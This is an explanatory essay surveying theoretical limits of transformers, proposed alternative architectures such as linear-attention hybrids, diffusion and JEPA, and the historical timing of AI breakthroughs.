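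Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising any reasonable budget of at least n steps to a slightly higher power, such as from n² to n^2.02, lets transformers solve additional problems. Their proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. Suppose that n steps and n^1.01 steps gave the same power. Padding the input with blank symbols shows that n^1.02 steps would then give no more power either, and repeating the argument extends this to n⁹ and beyond. But the classical theorem that computers can solve more problems with more time implies that n⁹ steps do give more power than n. The proof shows that problems requiring the extra steps exist, but it doesn't identify one of practical interest.

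Small experiments on trained networks agree with the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. Three of these are inherently serial, including composing permutations, as in the cup problem. The networks succeeded on those three only with chain of thought.

These results weaken the argument that fixed depth makes transformers unfit for reasoning, since reasoning models write at length before they answer. The results don't resolve Byrnes's objection about continual learning. With enough steps, a frozen transformer could in principle run any learning algorithm, including the one he thinks people use, but the theorems give no reason to think training would produce one that does.

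### One fixed network and inputs of any length

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this literature allows the network to change as the input grows. If longer inputs need more precision, they need a different network, whereas a company releases one network and uses it for inputs of every length. The paper asks what a single transformer can do with inputs of unlimited length.

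A transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on arbitrarily long inputs. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, each additional "+ 1" changes the answer. But the network can represent only a limited number of positions, so its position codes eventually repeat, and attention weights that become small enough round to zero. Beyond some length, it can't give a different answer to every sum, even if it writes out its steps.

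Infinite precision removes the rounding but leaves another problem. Qiao and colleagues proved that changing one symbol, other than the last, in an input of n tokens changes the output of a transformer with L layers by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the network. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. A network that has to prefer the right answer by some fixed margin will therefore fail on long enough sums, because a single changed digit can change the answer to a sum of any length.

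This may matter only at extremely large lengths. Without C, the bound for a two-layer network is already below 0.01 at 1,000 tokens, but for a 32-layer network it stays above 1 until the input reaches about 10⁶⁸ tokens. The formula therefore gives almost no information about deep networks at lengths anyone could use.

Another theorem is that, under certain conditions on the training procedure, there is zero probability of obtaining a transformer that uses a fixed step-by-step method to do arithmetic correctly at every length. A network that correctly answered every sum anyone will ever type would still count as a failure if it got one longer sum wrong. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an infinitely precise transformer could be Turing complete without these conditions.

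They then show that putting finite-precision transformers in a loop restores full computational power. Their agent has a memory outside the network, a decision module that chooses the next step or stops, and an execution module that carries out the step. Simple tools fetch material from the memory and write back the result. For the cups, the memory could hold the current order and the remaining swaps, and the execution module would apply one swap on each turn. As in a Turing machine, the network only has to encode a finite table of rules, while the memory can grow without limit.

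Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between one and 30 operators. GLM-4.5-Air got 72.9% right when it answered in a single response and 83.4% when it worked as an agent. On the longest expressions, agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher across three models. On short expressions, agents sometimes did worse because they had more steps at which to make a mistake. Thirty operations is far too few for the impossibility theorems to matter, so the experiment is better evidence that small steps and a reliable memory reduce ordinary errors, including the accumulating errors that worry LeCun.

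The proof supports the view that engineers can overcome a limit of the network by changing the software around it. Marcus could also cite it for his side, since the memory and tools are symbolic. But it is weak evidence for either side, because any laptop with enough storage has full computational power, and that doesn't make it intelligent.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

LLMs sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no LLM can avoid it. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define a set of "true" answers. The true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

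The proof is valid, but it chooses the true answers so that the models will make mistakes. It doesn't show that a model must make mistakes about medicine or history. It also counts any answer other than the true one as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Because the argument covers every computer program, it applies equally to LeCun's world models and Marcus's hybrids, so it gives no reason to replace the transformer.

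In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more practical, statistical argument. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, but it assumes that the model answers instead of abstaining and that its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data.

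Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues say that most tests discourage this. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" always rewards guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. A guess with an even chance of being right would then lose four points on average. They also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use, but it shows that a system can avoid false statements without knowing everything. If Kalai and colleagues are right, better tests and training could greatly reduce hallucination without a new architecture.

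### The cost of attention

The quadratic cost of attention affects models at the lengths people already use. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, give the computation for a text of n tokens as roughly proportional to

n²d + nd²

where d is the length of the list of numbers that the network keeps for each token. The first term comes from comparing tokens with one another, and the second from processing each token separately. Suppose d is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, the comparisons take a tenth as much computation as the rest at 1,000 tokens, the same amount at 10,000, and 100 times as much at a million.

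This computation doesn't restrict what a network can represent, but it affects what developers can afford to train. It also adds up over a long chain of thought, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Suppose a model reads a list of 100,000 swaps and then writes the order of the cups after each swap, using one token per swap and one per order. Writing the orders alone takes about 15 billion comparisons in each attention head (one of the units in a layer that make these comparisons in parallel). An ordinary program would update the order 100,000 times. An LLM that can write and run such a program avoids nearly all of this computation, but a program doesn't help when the model has to read a long novel or legal file closely.

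Attention takes a lot of computation, so developers have a commercial reason to look for designs in which it takes less, even if the transformer could reach AGI. Fichtl and colleagues think such designs may soon challenge the transformer's dominance, particularly in specialised fields and on small devices.

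## Architectures proposed to replace the transformer

No published design has displaced the transformer, but many recent open models have replaced most of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. Other proposals change how long a network computes on each word, the order in which it generates text, what it stores in memory or what it learns to predict. Few groups have tested these other proposals in models with more than a few billion parameters.

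### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention drops the softmax from ordinary attention, so the network no longer has to keep every earlier word's key and value. In its simplest form the output at word t is a plain sum, which can be regrouped:

yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · qₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

Because the table S doesn't depend on the query q, the network can add vₜkₜᵀ to it at each word and then discard that word's key and value. The work per word stays the same however long the text is.

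State-space models, which come from control theory, similarly update a hidden state by the rule hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ. In the best-known one, Mamba (2023), A and B depend on the current word, so that word affects what the network keeps. Mamba resembles an LSTM, but its update is linear. Two linear updates can be merged into one before the hidden state is known, which lets chips process a whole text in parallel during training.

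The fixed size saves memory but makes exact recall harder. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues report that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, one layer of standard attention in a model with 7 billion parameters needs 512 mebibytes of memory, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recent form of linear attention, needs about one. They also trained small networks to read a list of random bits and report the bit at a given position. The transformer was almost perfect. The Gated DeltaNet network got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%.

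This trade-off may be unavoidable. Fichtl and colleagues cite a proof that some comparisons between documents need quadratic time under any architecture, if the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture, is true. But Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a weaker version of the conjecture. If one of these survives checking, the conjecture is false too, and the proof's conclusion no longer follows.

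Some of these designs can do things that a transformer can't. Mamba is not among them, since it has the same TC⁰ limit and so can't follow five cups indefinitely either. The version of Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid can. Its update is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

where α and β lie between 0 and 1, α makes old material fade, and k has length 1. The part in brackets acts on whatever the table holds under the key k. If 2β is 1, it erases that content. As 2β approaches 2, it reverses the content's sign, and for a suitable key this amounts to a swap. Take a row holding the numbers 3 and 7, and the key (1, −1)/√2. Reversal turns the row into 7 and 3, while erasure turns it into 5 and 5 and loses the order. Fichtl and colleagues conclude that alternatives to attention don't fundamentally exceed the transformer's expressive power. That is right about Mamba but too broad, if the usual conjecture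 about TC⁰ holds.

### Hybrids

Because attention is good at recall and Gated DeltaNet is good at tracking changes, designers alternate layers of the two. Merrill and colleagues tested models on a task that needs both. A program lists some bits, sets five variables to positions in the list and swaps the variables many times. The model must then give the bit at one variable's final position. Only the hybrid stayed essentially perfect as the task grew. When they limited β so that the DeltaNet layers could no longer swap, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, not far above guessing. Their proof that transformers can't do this task at every length depends on the unproved conjecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a separate result, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, about how much intermediate text each kind of model needs.

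The best public comparison at a useful size is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Each has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on up to about 6 trillion tokens of nearly the same data. Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. It matched Olmo 3's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table gives scores after the last stage of base training.

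| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| MMLU Pro (harder general knowledge) | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| Programming, main set | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Programming, held-out set | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Finding and using facts in 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Finding and using facts in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid did slightly worse on short texts and better on long ones, the opposite of what its limited memory might suggest. One reason may be that three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers already used sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 4,096 tokens, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers. Their headline gain on long texts is 14 points, but that includes the effect of a new way of handling word positions. The table uses the same method for both models and shows a gain of 6 points.

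Kimi Linear, a hybrid that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in October 2025, was put to a harder test, a comparison with a model that had full attention in every layer. Moonshot trained both models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, and each had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for any one word. It reported that the hybrid did better overall and needed up to 75% less memory for past words. It needs less memory because only one layer in four uses full attention and keeps a growing store of past words. Those layers still compare every pair of words, so the model's computation is still quadratic, as *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* points out.

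In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models with various kinds of linear attention at several ratios of linear to full attention. General language modelling performance hardly changed with the ratio, but recall improved with more full attention. Merrill and colleagues found that a ratio of three to one worked best overall in models of up to a billion parameters.

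They also fitted the usual formula for how loss falls with scale:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference lets the hybrid bring the last term down to the same value with about 1.8 times fewer tokens. The exponents showed no detectable difference between the two architectures, so the hybrid's lead stays constant with scale. If algorithmic efficiency across the field grows threefold a year, a factor of 1.8 equals about half a year of progress. Merrill and colleagues project a slightly larger saving at 70 billion parameters, but they fitted the formula to models with no more than a billion parameters. Their error range for the difference in loss at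 10²² FLOP also includes zero.

It is also unclear why the hybrid learns faster. Merrill and colleagues argue that language consists of many separate tasks, and that a network able to express more of them learns more from the same text. Yet limiting β, which ruined performance on the swapping task, barely changed the scaling results, so something other than the ability to track swaps may be responsible.

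The advantage shrank after base training. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, reports in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the hybrid gained on knowledge but lost on extended reasoning when the team applied Olmo 3's recipe for instruction-following and reasoning. His best guess is that the recipe's examples, written by stronger models, suit the hybrid less well. Immature software also slowed the model so much that reinforcement learning took more compute than for the ordinary transformer.

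### Who uses them

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 use forms of Gated DeltaNet, as does Moonshot's Kimi Linear. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 use Mamba layers. Merrill and colleagues put the largest published hybrids of this kind at 9 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, so they are well beyond small laboratory experiments.

The Chinese company MiniMax used full attention in only one layer in eight of its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, but returned to full attention in every layer of its M2 model that October. MiniMax explained that the earlier design had matched full attention on standard tests but showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

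"Hybrid" can also mean a model that mixes kinds of attention and has no recurrent layers. Gemma 4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro combine sliding windows with full attention, and DeepSeek-V4 combines two compressed forms of attention. Fichtl and colleagues count such models as hybrids. In October 2025 they found no model known to use an alternative architecture in the top ten of the Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. By May 2026 models that mix kinds of attention had reached the top five for web development and the top 20 for general text. These models change which words attention covers, so they are much weaker evidence of a successor to the transformer than Qwen 3.5 is.

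The leading American companies disclose little about their models' architectures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described it as a transformer-style model and gave no further details of its architecture. The open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 are transformers that alternate full and sliding-window attention. Google described Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as a transformer with a mixture of experts, a design that sends each word through only some of the network's parameters. Anthropic hasn't described Claude's architecture. Lambert gave about even odds that at least one of the three leading closed models contains recurrent layers, but called this "a total guess".

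### More computation per word

A looped network passes its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. Running eight layers ten times gives the depth of 80 layers with a tenth of the weights. This addresses the limit on successive steps without making the model write them out as text.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens in 2025. At 180 billion tokens, they compared it with a non-looped model of the same size trained on the same data. The looped model solved about five times as many grade-school mathematics problems, although both scores were low. It also did far more computation per word, so the comparison doesn't show how much looping helps at equal compute.

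ByteDance's Ouro models, also from 2025, are the largest test by training data. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. ByteDance reported that they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters, but those models were trained on different data. A smaller, controlled experiment in the same paper is more informative. In it, looping helped a network combine facts but didn't let it store more of them. A looped model therefore uses less memory on the chip than a larger model with similar results, but it can't store as many facts.

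The Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted attention because it reportedly scored 40% on the first ARC-AGI test with only 27 million parameters. It runs a fast and a slow recurrent module together, a design its inventors likened to the brain. ARC Prize repeated the test in August 2025 and measured 32% on hidden puzzles. It then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of similar size and found that the score barely changed. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that repeatedly refined the answer, and any network can use such a loop. The model was trained only on puzzles and can't process language.

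### Many words at once

An LLM writes from left to right and can correct a word only by writing more. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. In each round it predicts every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and predicts the rest again using the words on both sides. Filling several blanks per round can make it faster than left-to-right writing.

In February 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. It performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, which had trained on 15 trillion. The researchers also trained diffusion and left-to-right models on identical data at a range of smaller compute budgets, and the two kinds performed about equally well.

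Filling several blanks at once can produce mismatched words, because the model chooses each word independently of the others in that round. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit two blanks, it can write "New Angeles". Using more rounds reduces such errors but slows the model. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote nearly 1,500 tokens a second in May 2025. Google reported that it matched the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on programming but scored 40% on graduate-level science questions, against Flash-Lite's 57%.

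Diffusion's main advantage may be that it makes better use of limited data, rather than that it is faster. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that when models train repeatedly on a fixed set of text, left-to-right models stop benefiting after a few passes, while diffusion models keep improving and eventually overtake them. Each pass hides different words, so a diffusion model gets many exercises from the same sentence. This partly answers the complaint that LLMs need too much text, but it takes much more compute. The network inside LLaDA is still a transformer, so diffusion doesn't point to a new architecture.

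### Memories that learn during use

Gated DeltaNet's table can be seen as a very small learner. Suppose a network should return v when given k. The squared error of the table's answer is ‖Sk − v‖², and one step of gradient descent on half that error gives

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

which is the same erase-and-write rule, apart from the fading and the scaling of the terms. Reading a text thus trains the table on it.

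Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024, replaces the table with a small multilayer neural network that can store more complicated relations. The memory's weights change while the model reads. A surprising passage produces a large error and therefore a large change to the weights, and old material gradually fades. Attention handles recent text, and a third set of weights, fixed after training, holds knowledge about the task.

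Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters on about 30 billion tokens and reported better results than transformers of the same size, especially at retrieving facts from very long texts. They didn't release their code. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that models with the memory consistently did better than models with attention alone, but that the full design didn't always beat established models because it has to divide the text into chunks.

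Behrouz's group generalised the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). In a standard network, activations change with every word, but weights stay fixed after training. Their Hope model has a series of memories that update at different rates, so the fast ones can adapt to the current text while the slow ones retain longer-lasting information. It outperformed comparable transformers at up to 1.3 billion parameters. This family comes closest to what Byrnes says is missing, because its weights change during use. But the experiments cover only adaptation over a long text or a short series of tasks, and nobody has shown such a model becoming expert in a field over months.

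### Predicting summaries

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. One encodes a video with parts hidden, and the other encodes the whole video. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first. The encoders could make every prediction perfect but useless by giving every video the same list. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first and passing no error signal through it.

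In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train an added predictor that takes actions into account. The system could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. Each plan covers only a few seconds of movement towards a goal shown in a picture, so the system is far from general physical competence.

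Meta's VL-JEPA, from December 2025, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison involving language. It answers questions about images and video by predicting a summary of the answer's meaning, which a small decoder turns into words only when needed. It outperformed a standard model that had the same vision encoder and training data, while using half as many trainable parameters. The summary discards exact wording, which is harmless when describing a scene but a serious problem when writing a program or a proof. Nobody has published a model of this kind that writes and reasons like a leading LLM. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the changes that could amount to a paradigm shift, but treat Mamba and its relatives as evolutions of the present approach.

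### Designs found by AI systems

Some architectures already come from automated search. STAR, a program from Liquid AI, encodes each design as a string of numbers, then combines and mutates the best designs over many generations. Fichtl and colleagues report that a slightly modified STAR design became LFM2, a family of small models for phones and laptops. LFM2 mixes short convolutions, which combine a few neighbouring words, with some attention layers. STAR chooses among parts that people supplied, so its search is closer to optimisation than to research.

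In July 2025, a Chinese group described ASI-Arch, a system in which LLM agents proposed designs, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The group reported that 1,773 experiments had produced 106 linear-attention architectures that outperformed human-designed ones. The models and most of the margins were small, and picking the best of so many trials tends to select designs that scored well partly by chance. No independent group appears to have confirmed an advantage in models large enough to interest a major developer.

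### When a transformer stops being one

Whether a successor has arrived depends partly on what counts as a transformer. In Olmo Hybrid, three-quarters of the layers that mix information between words do not use ordinary (softmax) attention. Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, has a question on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, which it defines as a model in which attention does most of the mixing. This definition includes linear attention, so Olmo Hybrid probably qualifies, but it would not if only softmax attention counted.

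Mamba-2 is even harder to classify. Glukhov explains in *What Comes After LLMs?* that its state-space layer computes the same thing as a restricted form of linear attention, so whether it counts as attention depends on which description one prefers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka finds the ratio of layer types more informative than the label.

The outcome of one bet may depend on what counts as a transformer. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush, then a professor at Cornell, that a "Transformer-like" model would hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. The bet has under three months to run. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the same proposition, Rush told a trader that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. That doesn't settle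 whether a model with one attention layer in four counts.

The market gave Frankle's side 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Twenty Metaculus forecasters gave a 98% chance of "yes" on a question about the same date, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The gap probably reflects uncertainty about wording and thin trading more than different beliefs about technology. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* removes most of the ambiguity by counting hybrids as transformers. It gave a 15% chance that transformers would lose that position, though just six people had traded.

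Based on what developers have published, Frankle looks likely to win his bet with Rush, because every strong hybrid still includes attention. The bet would be harder to settle if a closed model led most tests and its developer did not disclose its architecture.

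## When past breakthroughs arrived

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander bases his estimate of how soon a new paradigm might arrive on the dates of six landmarks on the way to today's LLMs: neural networks (1950s), the multilayer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024). The gaps from 1967 onwards are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so breakthroughs seem to be arriving faster.

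A few reasonable changes remove most of that acceleration. One is to add the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation and the 1997 paper on the LSTM, both of which Alexander leaves out. Another is to date deep learning to 2012, when a network known as AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. A third is to stop at the transformer, on the grounds that the later advances were smaller. With these changes, the gaps between breakthroughs are 19, 11, 15 and 5 years.

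| Advance | Alexander's date (gap) | Revised date (gap) | Obstacle it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neural networks | 1950s | – | Programmers had to write every rule themselves |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1967 | 1967 | One adjustable layer can't compute functions such as "exclusive or" |
| Popularised backpropagation | – | 1986 (19 years) | Few researchers knew an efficient way to train hidden layers |
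| LSTM | – | 1997 (11 years) | The error signal faded over long sequences |
| Deep learning | 2010 (43 years) | 2012 (15 years) | Networks with many layers seemed impractical to train |
| Transformer | 2017 (7 years) | 2017 (5 years) | Recurrent networks had to process words in order |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback | 2022 (5 years) | – | Models continued a text instead of following a request |
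| Chain of thought | 2024 (2 years) | – | Models did little computation before answering |

The average gap falls only slightly, from about 14 years with Alexander's dates to 12.5 with the revised ones. But the median gap rises from 6 years to 13, and the time since the latest breakthrough rises from 2 years to 9.

### What each advance made possible

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, has compiled the most detailed rival record. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates the start of deep learning to 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa built networks one layer at a time in Soviet Ukraine. They fitted each layer by regression, then removed the units that didn't help on separate data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In 1967 the Japanese researcher Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient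 descent. He and a student used a network with two adjustable layers to separate patterns that a single layer could not. Computation cost billions of times more than it does now, so nobody could take the method much further.

Backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass through a network for each small improvement, whereas testing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs. Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, according to Schmidhuber's earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

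Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams therefore did not invent backpropagation in 1986, and Hinton has agreed that many people found it before them. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), he said their contribution was to show what networks learn with it. One of their networks learned the relationships in two family trees. It developed its own features for each person, such as their generation, and used these to infer relationships not in its training data.

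The two dates for deep learning, 2010 and 2012, mark different achievements. Before 2010, many researchers thought that a network with many layers needed separate training on unlabelled data before backpropagation would work. In 2010, Dan Ciresan, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors and set a record for recognising handwritten digits. In 2012, AlexNet persuaded far more people that deep learning worked. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry in that year's ImageNet competition.

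Schmidhuber would give more credit to DanNet, a network similar to AlexNet that his own team built, which won four image contests in 2011 and 2012 before AlexNet's victory. He acknowledges that writing a history that features his own work looks like a conflict of interest. His preferred date would move the deep-learning breakthrough by only a year, but the choice between 1967 and 1986 for the start of useful multilayer networks moves the previous breakthrough by almost two decades.

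Alexander's last two entries changed how developers train LLMs and how people use them. Given a question, GPT-3 might answer it or continue with a list of similar questions, since both are plausible text. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same request, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the LLM to produce answers that the second network scored highly. The raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. For reasoning models, developers then extended reinforcement learning to long chains of thought. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *2025*, dates that change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

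### From idea to effect

Every date in these lists depends on whether it marks when somebody had the idea or when the idea made a difference, and the two can be decades apart.

| Idea | First description | Widely recognised effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's paper, 1986 | 16 years |
| Convolutional network | Fukushima's Neocognitron, 1979 | AlexNet, 2012 | 33 years |
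| LSTM | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's paper, 1997 | Best results in speech and translation, 2013–2015 | 16–18 years |
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues' paper, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Training on human preferences | Christiano and colleagues' paper, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Chain of thought | Wei and colleagues' paper, 2022 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Under 3 years |

Backpropagation became popular after 1986, but then support vector machines, a rival method, did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been one of backpropagation's best results. Hinton says the machine-learning community "really lost interest" as a result. Interest later returned, and Schmidhuber counts four decades from Linnainmaa's thesis to the general acceptance of backpropagation for deep networks.

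A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across an image, so it can recognise an edge or an eye wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima designed the basic architecture in 1979 and described it in English in a 1980 paper, *Neocognitron*, but he didn't train it with backpropagation. Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun's team did the same for handwritten postcodes in 1989. Banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Computer vision as a whole switched to convolutional networks only after AlexNet combined the architecture with a large collection of photographs and fast chips in 2012. That was 33 years after Fukushima's design, though the delay was much shorter if a successful product is enough to count as a breakthrough.

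The LSTM was also slow to be adopted. In 2006, nine years after the LSTM was published, Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that the hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, still dominated speech recognition.

The transformer, by contrast, gave the best results in translation from the start, and the five-year delay is the time it then took to get to ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of this delay to scaling, but OpenAI had built GPT-3 by mid-2020. Almost half of the five years came after that, while OpenAI worked on training with human feedback, among other things. If a new paradigm also needed another idea to become useful, having the compute ready would remove only part of the delay.

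The delays in the table get much shorter over time. Researchers now share code and ideas quickly, and companies can test a promising method at scale within months. But some of the shortening is an artefact, because the table contains only ideas that have already succeeded. It can't show a delay of more than nine years for an idea published in 2017. If another idea from that year takes 30 years to succeed, it won't appear in such a table until 2047.

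The choice of date also affects Alexander's most recent gaps. Paul Christiano and colleagues published their method for training on human preferences in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. Jason Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, the same month OpenAI announced InstructGPT. If each of the three entries is dated to its first paper, the gaps after the transformer are zero and five years instead of five and two, and the acceleration since 2017 disappears.

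### Waiting for data

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that researchers were focusing on the wrong dates. He compared the age of the algorithm behind each of six famous AI successes with the age of the data it used.

| Success | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
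| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's software plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| **Average** | **About 18 years** | **Under 3 years** |

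Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms for many breakthroughs already exist in the literature and only need a large, high-quality dataset. If so, building datasets could produce breakthroughs several times faster than looking for new algorithms.

The comparison is uneven because he dates each algorithm from its earliest ancestor but each dataset from the particular collection that the system used. GoogLeNet was a variant of the convolutional networks of 1989, but that variant was new in 2014. Dating the algorithm as strictly as the data would reduce its age from 25 years to almost nothing. All six cases are also successes, so they can't show how often a large new dataset leads to no breakthrough. Hardware matters too. Deep Blue, for example, relied on hundreds of chips made specially for chess.

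Wissner-Gross also thought existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long creative works within a few years, given the right data. GPT-4 did well on many standardised exams in 2023, but it used the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues invented a year after he wrote. By his way of dating algorithms, the transformer could count as a variant of an older one, since attention was already in use by 2014, but so could almost any invention.

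Jack Morris, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about LLMs in 2025, in an essay republished as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four breakthroughs: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, training with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He thinks the basic mechanisms of all four existed by the 1990s, and that each time developers gained a new source of data they could use at scale. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, transformers from the text of the web, and chatbots from human judgements about good answers. Reasoning models learn from verifiers, which are programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers.

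Morris dates the human-feedback method to InstructGPT, but Christiano and colleagues had published it in 2017. The error doesn't weaken his argument, which is about when developers first used each data source at scale.

His boldest claim is that the transformer may not have been necessary. Without it, he says, developers might have trained LSTMs or state-space models on the web. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed about as well as the transformer BERT on the same data. An OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes goes further, observing that nearly every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point" when trained on the same dataset.

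Most of the difficulty lies in that condition, because enough training time might be a week for one architecture and a century for another. The text was not new in 2017 either. According to Wissner-Gross, Google's translation system used a collection of 1.8 trillion tokens in 2005. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens 15 years later. Google's collection was probably less varied, but researchers in 2005 mainly lacked computers and methods that could learn from so much text. Compilers have existed since the 1950s, but developers could use them to train reasoning models only once LLMs could program well enough to produce some correct answers.

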